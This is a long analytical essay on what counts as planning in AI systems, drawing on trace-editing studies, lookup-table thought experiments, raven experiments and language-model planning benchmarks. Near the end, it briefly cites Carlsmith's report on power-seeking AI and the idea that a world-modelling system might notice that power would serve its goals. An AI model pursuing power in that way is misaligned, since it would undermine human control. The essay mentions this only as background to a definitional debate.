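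Based on such results, Kambhampati, a co-author of the maze study, calls traces in general "mumblings" whose meaning may have nothing to do with any reasoning that took place (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026).

The experiment shows only that a network can benefit from a trace that contains no relevant search. A network trained on relevant searches may still use them, because two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to edit its trace and see whether its path changed.

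The validity test is also very strict, since a single bad entry makes a whole trace invalid. A person who miscounts once while comparing two routes has still compared them. The result for trace length is also more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Across all maze types, trace length had little to do with how long A* needed. But the rank correlation between the two was 0.98 when the network trained on corridor mazes was tested on new ones, so harder mazes of a familiar kind did get longer traces.

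In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) put examples of searches with backtracking into the prompt and had the language model restate the current state at intervals. This method used no outside checker, yet it beat earlier methods that did, as well as the human average of about 78% on a set of blocks puzzles. The result is good evidence against the claim that language models always need a checker to produce sound plans, although the model was given examples of search to follow.

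But example searches that jumped at random between failed attempts, then ended with the correct steps, worked about as well as searches with sensible choices. On the puzzle of making 24, accuracy was 70% with the random examples and 71% with the sensible ones. The language models apparently only needed to see that search was expected. They still had to write their own trace for the new problem, unlike the maze networks, whose traces described the wrong maze.

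### Written lookahead in four-in-a-row

Chen and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of ordinary reasoning traces. Their comparison of short-sighted and far-sighted formulas showed that language models mostly chose as if they had looked one ply ahead. The games came from a tournament in which every pair of 27 language models played four times. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the trace analysis covered the 14 models with complete traces. These models played in 1,092 of the games.

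GPT-5 read each trace and built a tree of every move and reply that the player had explicitly considered. To check the trees, the researchers drew 140 of them by hand. GPT-5's trees matched theirs in maximum depth for 98.6% of these traces and matched completely for 75%. Most of the mismatches were small.

The trees were wide and shallow. The longest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies, with model averages ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. Models that considered more first moves won more games. After controlling for this, the researchers found no detectable effect of looking further ahead. The analysis covered only 14 models, and breadth and depth tended to rise together, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from depth.

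The list of first moves a model wrote down was a strong clue to its choice when the list was short, but added little when it was long. So in models that search narrowly, much of the decision depends on which moves they consider at all, as recognition theories hold for chess masters.

#### How much the deeper moves count

Chen and colleagues also fitted a formula that can give the deeper moves any amount of influence. The value of a position in the tree is

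(1 − γ) × its value at first glance + γ × its value after the best reply in the trace

where γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a trace considers two moves. The first looks worth 3, but the opponent's best reply would reduce it to 0. The second looks worth 2, and the best reply would reduce it to 1.5. A player with γ at 0 chooses the first move and a player with γ at 1 chooses the second, with the change coming at 0.4.

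The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general way of valuing positions, γ was zero for ten of the 13 models with enough data, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 0.21 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at its two levels of effort. Some models may therefore have made modest use of their deeper lookahead.

#### Cutting pieces out of a trace

A formula can predict a choice without describing its cause, so the researchers also edited the traces of three models. They deleted certain paragraphs, gave the model the rest of its own trace, and had it choose again. A *branch* here means all the paragraphs about one candidate move and what might follow from it.

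| Text missing from the trace | Moves that changed, in each of the three models |
|---|---|
| The final decision | Between 0.0% and 2.1% |
| The final decision and the largest branch of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The final decision and the whole branch of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but with first-step paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but with paragraphs on the opponent's replies restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

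These models' answers depend partly on their traces, unlike in the mazes with swapped traces. Deleting the branch about the chosen move had more effect than deleting another branch. But even without that branch, the models made the same move in 40 to 68% of cases, perhaps because the opening paragraphs, which describe the board and its threats, already pointed to it.

The last two rows suggest that the deeper text hardly matters, since restoring the first step was almost enough to bring back the original choices. However, a first-step paragraph could include a verdict, such as that a move looks strong, which the model had reached by working through the replies. Restoring the paragraph would then restore the result of the lookahead without the lookahead itself. The fitted formulas don't have this problem, and they also suggest that the deeper text hardly matters, so the conclusion is probably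 right for most of these models.

The test also provides little evidence about whether the model compared a rejected move with the chosen one, since deleting the rejected move should leave the choice unchanged either way. A better test would be to rewrite the rejected move's branch so that it leads to a win, and see whether the model switches to that move.

#### Why look ahead and then ignore it?

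Chen and colleagues suggest that looking only a short way ahead may be sensible for a language model if its predictions are unreliable. A model that gets each imagined move right 90% of the time gets a whole line of five moves right only 59% of the time, so it would do well to rely on the first step. If this explanation is correct, better simulation should lead to deeper planning. They also suggest that the networks may be bad at carrying values back through a long text, or may have learned to look for immediate threats instead. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats did win more often.

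The study is limited to one game and 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Its comparison with people is uneven, because the human figure of four to six plies comes from a model fitted to people's moves, while the figure for language models comes from counting what they wrote. A language model might look further ahead than its written reasoning shows, just as Leela looks ahead without writing anything.

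### Which parts of the requirement the traces meet

All of these traces satisfy the timing condition, because the language model writes them after it receives the problem and before it answers. They differ in which of the other conditions they satisfy.

| System | Simulation | Alternatives | Comparison | Choice depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream of Search on Countdown | Yes, with some arithmetic errors | Yes | Yes, against the target | Yes, the answer is in the trace |
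| Reasoning models in four-in-a-row | Yes, usually one or two plies | Yes, several first moves | Probably, of first steps | Partly, and little on deeper moves |
| Maze network with correct traces | Usually | Yes | Yes, by A*'s costs | Not tested |
| Maze network with swapped traces | Not of the right maze | Not in the right maze | Not in the right maze | No |

Stream of Search meets the whole requirement if written steps count as search. Its model is small and has a narrow skill, but it is enough to refute the view that a system producing one token at a time can't search. Kambhampati could object that the model only imitates the form of its training data and can't guarantee its results. Both points may be true, but a search program with a bug still searches even though it can't guarantee its results.

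The network with swapped traces is a difficult case for anyone who judges whether a system plans by what it writes. Its text looks like a search but is unrelated to the problem. Even so, it produces a correct path more often than a network that writes real searches. A defender of the search requirement can say that this network doesn't plan, or that it searches internally while writing about another maze. Only examining its activations could support the second answer.

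The reasoning models in four-in-a-row fall in between. They write out sequences of moves, but they mostly seem to choose by comparing the positions that follow from a single move. HSP's hill climbing also compared the states one action ahead, but it went on to produce a whole sequence of actions. A language model that picks one move, waits for its opponent's reply and starts again may never have a plan longer than that move, even when it writes out the next three in its trace.

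## Process-based and capacity-based criteria for planning

The maze network trained on swapped traces usually finds correct paths through mazes of a familiar kind, although the search it writes out belongs to a different maze. Whether it plans depends on the criterion. A *process-based criterion* concerns how a system arrives at its actions, while a *capacity-based criterion* concerns only the range of problems it can solve. The search requirement is process-based, so the unrelated search is evidence against planning. On a capacity-based criterion, the network plans if it can solve enough new mazes, regardless of the text it writes.

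### A machine that looks up every answer

The best argument for looking inside a system is a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that start with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine can therefore talk sensibly about anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

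Block aimed this example at people who define intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly. They prefer "capacity" to "behaviour" because a paralysed person, or someone who hides how clever they are, could respond sensibly under other conditions. But the machine has this capacity too, so if it isn't intelligent, the capacity is not enough for intelligence.

A planning version would be a table that stores the next move for every combination of start and goal. For some puzzles, this table is easy to build. In the 8-puzzle, numbered tiles slide around a 3 by 3 grid with one empty space until they are in order. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) gives the number of solvable boards as 181,440. Each board allows at most four moves, so a table with the best move for each board takes up about 45 kilobytes and solves every one in the fewest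 possible moves. If the goal can also be any of these boards, the table needs about 33 billion entries, or 8 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

Few people would say that this table plans, however well it performs. As with Schoppers's universal plans, the planning happened when somebody filled in the table.

But Block's argument gives the search requirement less support than it seems to. He claims only that behaviour is intelligent only if it doesn't come from the kind of processing his machine uses. He doesn't name a kind that all intelligent systems share, and regrets that he can't say more about the "richness" the machine lacks. Somebody can deny that the table is a planner and still accept CHEF, the partial-order planners or a program that follows the table-first method as planners. A defender of the search requirement needs a further argument to show that a planner must simulate and compare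 sequences of actions.

### The size of the table

The table soon becomes too large for anyone to build. For ten blocks, the 3.5 quadrillion pairs of start and goal would fill about 175 disks of 20 terabytes, at one byte per pair. For 20 blocks, there are about 6 × 10^36 pairs even counting only those in which the start and goal are both single towers. Sixty blocks can form a single tower in about 8 × 10^81 ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number of conversations in Block's example grows just as fast, and he puts it at around 10^1500.

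So if a real system can solve new problems of this size, it must get its answers from something much smaller than a table that lists them. A wide enough capacity therefore shows something about process, but not whether the system searches, because the table-first method is also much smaller than that list.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a fair reply to anyone who offers capacity as a definition, but it doesn't count against using capacity as a practical test for existing systems.

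Block also considers an amendment based on Newell and Simon's work, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. He points out that this is already a condition on the system's internal processing. The amendment is also ambiguous, because a lookup table may pass a short test if a system only has to postpone the explosion, while people may fail if it has to avoid the explosion altogether.

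Another of Block's machines avoids the combinatorial explosion by calculating the path of every particle in a person's body and then typing whatever the person would have typed. Block thinks that when the person would be doing philosophy, this machine is only computing paths. His verdict is less convincing here than it is for the table. If the person were a fire commander imagining a rescue, the calculation would include counterparts of every step in the commander's thinking, which the table lacks.

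A later reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. A similar reply can be made about planning. If the rules of the 8-puzzle change, the lookup table keeps producing the old moves, and an observer can see this from the moves alone.

### Crediting planners without looking inside

The best argument for a capacity-based criterion is that people credit each other with planning without inspecting anyone's algorithm. For example, a client can see that a builder who orders the windows before the walls go up has planned the job, without confirming that the builder compared two sequences of actions.

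A process-based test can also exclude unfamiliar mechanisms. Block himself imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds work differently, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. The Sokoban network is a real example. Researchers needed probes to discover how it builds its routes, and a checklist based on 1970s search programs could easily have missed this mechanism.

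One reply is that we know a lot about people before we watch them plan. They have similar brains, none of them can memorise 10^36 answers, and each of us knows what it is like to think ahead. Their success is therefore good evidence that they thought ahead, but success may be weaker evidence of this in a machine with an enormous memory.

People also withdraw credit when they learn that someone used certain methods. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He seems to be a genius until somebody finds out how he does it. So our ordinary judgements of skill depend partly on process, even though we rarely check what the process is.

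### Stones, tokens and ravens

Researchers can't ask animals how they chose, so they have long argued about what success on a planning task shows. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised ravens, with four birds in each of two tasks. In the tool task, a stone of the right size opened an apparatus with food inside. In the bartering task, a person gave food in return for a token. Wild ravens don't habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter, so success would be hard to explain as a specialised instinct like the one for hiding food.

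The birds first learned what the stone and the token were for. Before the tool test, they also saw the apparatus with food in it when they had no stone. An hour later, in a different place, they could pick one object from a tray with the stone and three useless objects. The apparatus came back 15 minutes after that. The bartering test worked the same way. Later experiments lengthened the wait, or added to the tray a small piece of food that the birds could eat at once.

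| Experiment | Wait before the object was useful | Food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| 4 | Almost none | Yes | 100% | 100% |

Random choice would give 25% in the first two experiments and 20% in the others. The birds didn't always use what they had chosen. In experiment 1, they exchanged about 78% of the tokens they picked. One bird worked out how to open the apparatus without a stone, so the researchers left her out of the later tool tests.

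Kabadayi and Osvath stress two results. In experiment 1, every bird picked the right object on its first trial in each task, before it could have formed a habit of choosing from the tray. The birds also chose the right object more often in experiment 4 than in experiment 3. If the stone and token had become attractive in themselves, the length of the wait shouldn't have mattered. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens can plan in general, as apes can.

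#### A simulated bird that can't imagine anything

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a simple learning model produces much the same results. It stores a value v for each action in each situation, and a value w for each situation or object. After an action leads to something new, both values move towards what followed:

v increases by α · (u′ + w′ − v)

w increases by α · (u′ + w′ − w)

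Here u′ is the inborn value of what followed, such as food, w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate.

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.2, as in Lind's simulations, and a bird takes a token, meets the person, hands over the token and gets food worth 6. Ignoring the small cost Lind assigns to each action, the person gains a value of 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. The token gains nothing yet, because the person had no value when the bird took the token. On the next round, the token gains 0.2 × 1.2, or 0.24. After 35 exchanges, the number the ravens had in training, the token and the person are both worth nearly 6.

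Lind gave the small piece of food a value of 2. Under his rule for choosing, a bird that has learned these values is about 55 times as likely to take the token as the food. The bird seems to show self-control, but it doesn't represent the person or the later meal when it chooses.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure. Like the ravens, they did well in experiment 1, worse in experiment 3 and almost perfectly in experiment 4. The model also matched the lower scores of orangutans and bonobos in a similar study from 2006. Those apes had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. Without w, the model failed, because taking a token never brings food immediately.

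This weakens both results that Kabadayi and Osvath stress. Training had already made the right objects valuable before the first trial. In experiment 4, the last one, the birds could get food immediately after every correct choice, so the objects' values rose further.

The match is rough, though, because the model chose the stone less often than the real birds did, and its performance with tokens fell less than theirs in experiment 3. Lind also had to guess the starting values. He claims only that the experiments can't rule out that ravens learn this way. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a later review, still lists planning in ravens as debated.

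The two sides disagree about process. Kabadayi and Osvath say that planning requires, among other skills, mentally representing a distant event. But in a reply to critics, they defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas for which it has no predisposition. Lind points out that his model meets this definition even though it can't simulate anything. If the definition is right, the model plans, and whether real ravens plan doesn't depend on whether they work the same way.

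Lind suggests tests without rewards, as in devaluation studies. For example, ravens could learn to use two tools on two boxes, see one box open and empty, and then choose a tool. In Lind's model, seeing the empty box lowers the value of the box but not of the tool. The tool's value changes only when the bird next takes it to the box. The model therefore could not explain a raven switching tools immediately, though a successor representation might.

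### What benchmark scores establish

Most tests of planning in language models are capacity-based. A program checks whether the plan works without examining how the model found it.

PlanBench, a set of problems from Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, was an early standard. GPT-4 failed most of its blocks puzzles, and o1 later solved nearly all those with ordinary names. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) notes that these puzzles have at most five blocks. Five blocks have 501 arrangements, so a table of about 250,000 entries would cover every pair of start and goal, and a high score on such small problems can't rule out lookup.

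Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and the conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
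| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |

This result refutes the claim that language models can't produce long, correct plans without outside help. But the models used far more computing power than the conventional planners, and any valid plan counted as a solution, even if it wasn't the shortest.

Gemini often recognised a disguised domain from its structure, for example by noticing that the problem was Sokoban. But it never recognised four of the eight domains, and in those four it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names. Its written reasoning shows that it often uses the table-first method on blocks problems. So part of its score comes from a method that is excellent planning by a capacity-based criterion but doesn't meet the search requirement.

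#### The same model in a different set-up

Schepanowski and Ling had found much less ability a few months earlier. They asked four language models to solve fifty 8-puzzles without tools. The 45-kilobyte table would have solved all fifty, but the best model, GPT-5-Thinking, solved 30% on the first attempt and 68% after up to three more tries with feedback and a hint about the length of the shortest solution.

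In a final condition, the researchers listed the legal moves and asked for only one move at a time. No model solved a single puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board every time. Schepanowski and Ling see this as a failure of planning. But each request contained only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so a model had no way to carry a plan from one move to the next, and a person with no memory of earlier moves might also go round in circles.

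A language model can do worse acting step by step as an agent than writing a whole plan, even when the agent keeps its history. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., October 2026) compared the two approaches. An agent could ask for the full problem, plan it all and then carry out the plan, so acting should never have been harder. Yet the best success rate was 78% for written plans and 40% for agents. The agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and one illegal action ended the attempt.

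The systems also identified fewer than 10% of the unsolvable problems as unsolvable. A planner that never detects impossible goals lacks an important capacity, and a test with only solvable problems would not reveal this. The study covered four models, including the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer ones may do better.

#### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. It consists of small games with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to discover both. The score depends on success and the number of actions. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline, which is the median for people who finished that level.

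| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The March score comes from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, and the July score from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two November 2026 scores in the standard set-up are from Zvi Mowshowitz's posts that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

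Neither set-up let the models run code. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI had described a similar change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings, while no leading model had got past the first level without them. A score therefore measures the combined capacity of a model and its memory.

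ARC-AGI-3 scores give slightly more evidence about process than most scores do. In the set-up that kept its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A system that solved the games by random trial would need far more actions. In the standard set-up, Astra also wrote notes that list several future actions in order, such as which parts of a mechanism to extend and shorten. These notes are written plans, but ARC Prize's examples don't show Astra comparing one plan with another.

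When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a separate test, Astra wrote search programs for individual games. In Zeng and colleagues' system, models write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan. The system scored about 99% on the public games. Both combinations of model and code can meet even the procedural reading of the search requirement, because a routine outside the model can do the searching.

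The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the results impressive but complained that outsiders don't know what is "under the hood", which makes him less sure what the model can and can't do. This is a practical reason to care about process, because a test score is evidence about problems like those in the test, and knowing how the model solves them helps predict how it will do on different ones.

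### Positions in between

Several criteria avoid both extremes. They exclude the lookup table without requiring a search.

#### Success over a stated range

A system could count as a planner for a given range of problems if it solves most new problems in that range, and the range contains more problems than it could store answers for in a table. This criterion fits the language model results well, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems in one of Corrêa and colleagues' domains and only 16 in another. It therefore makes sense to say where the model can plan and how well.

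Chapman's Blockhead is a difficult case for this criterion. It copies stacks correctly from more arrangements of blocks than any table could list, but it doesn't represent any step beyond the next few movements. We could exclude it by saying that copying stacks is too narrow a range, but we would then have to decide how wide the range must be, and the complexity argument suggests that no real system can cover every planning problem.

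#### The right response to a change

Another test is to change the goal, the available actions or the obstacles and see whether the system adjusts. The 8-puzzle table fails when the rules change, but HSP passes because it works from a description of the actions.

Brooks's robot curves around a chair that somebody has just moved, adjusting correctly to the obstacle without planning a detour. A test for planning should therefore be stricter and require the system to change what it does now because of something that will matter only later. A driver who hears that a bridge 20 miles ahead is closed and takes a different road out of town passes this test. The robot can't pass it because it responds only to what its sensors detect nearby.

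Even the stricter test doesn't show when the system did the computation behind its choice. If a door closes in Dyna's maze, Dyna may fail the test just after learning of the change and pass it after enough replay. Someone who thinks planning can happen in the background will count the later pass as evidence of planning, but anyone who requires simulation at the moment of choice will need to examine what the system computes at that moment.

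#### Choices that depend on predicted consequences

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power could threaten humanity's survival. In comments on the reviews of that report, he and reviewer Ben Garfinkel discussed what planning is.

Garfinkel suggested that planners can improve their decisions without further learning. A chess player, for example, can find better moves by imagining more games. The Go program AlphaGo could do something similar when its search was on. With the search off, it would play whatever move its network recommended and could not use extra time to improve on it. Garfinkel allowed that a network might plan in a looser sense if one forward pass did roughly the same work as a search, but thought that eight layers were too few for much of this.

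Carlsmith preferred the looser sense, in which a system plans when "something like simulations are happening" and these at least partly determine its output "in the right way". He cared about this kind of planning because he found the argument about power most convincing for a system that models the world and notices that power would help it reach its goals. A system could notice this without improving its general policy.

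Both views face difficult cases. Players in van Opheusden and colleagues' study looked further ahead when they had more time, but played no better. If planning requires that more thinking leads to better decisions, as in Garfinkel's test, these players were not planning, although they were clearly looking ahead. The test works better as a description of what planners can usually do.

Like the search requirement, Carlsmith's definition requires simulation and requires the choice to depend on it, but it doesn't require the planner to consider alternatives or compare them. It therefore includes the commander who imagined one rescue and ordered it. Leela's network probably qualifies too, at least in hard puzzles, because changing its representation of a later move changes the move it chooses.

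But Pengi may also qualify, because its prediction of where an ice cube will stop affects whether the penguin kicks the cube. Its designers insist that it doesn't plan. To exclude Pengi, we would have to say that predicting one event is not enough like a simulation, but the definition includes no threshold for how similar the two must be.

The phrase "in the right way" is also necessary. Suppose a firefighter pictures a rescue so vividly that he panics and runs. Imagining the rescue caused him to run, but he didn't choose to run because of what he predicted. To count as planning, the prediction has to affect the choice by indicating whether an action would lead to the goal. Researchers could test for this in a network by changing a predicted consequence and checking whether the choice changes accordingly. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning similarly relies on cause and effect.

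Under this criterion, whether the table-first method counts as planning depends on how it is carried out. A robot that looks at the blocks, makes the move the method calls for and looks again doesn't predict anything, so it isn't planning. But a program that writes out the whole plan in advance has to predict the arrangement after each move to choose the next one, so it is planning, even though it follows the same rule and never considers an alternative.
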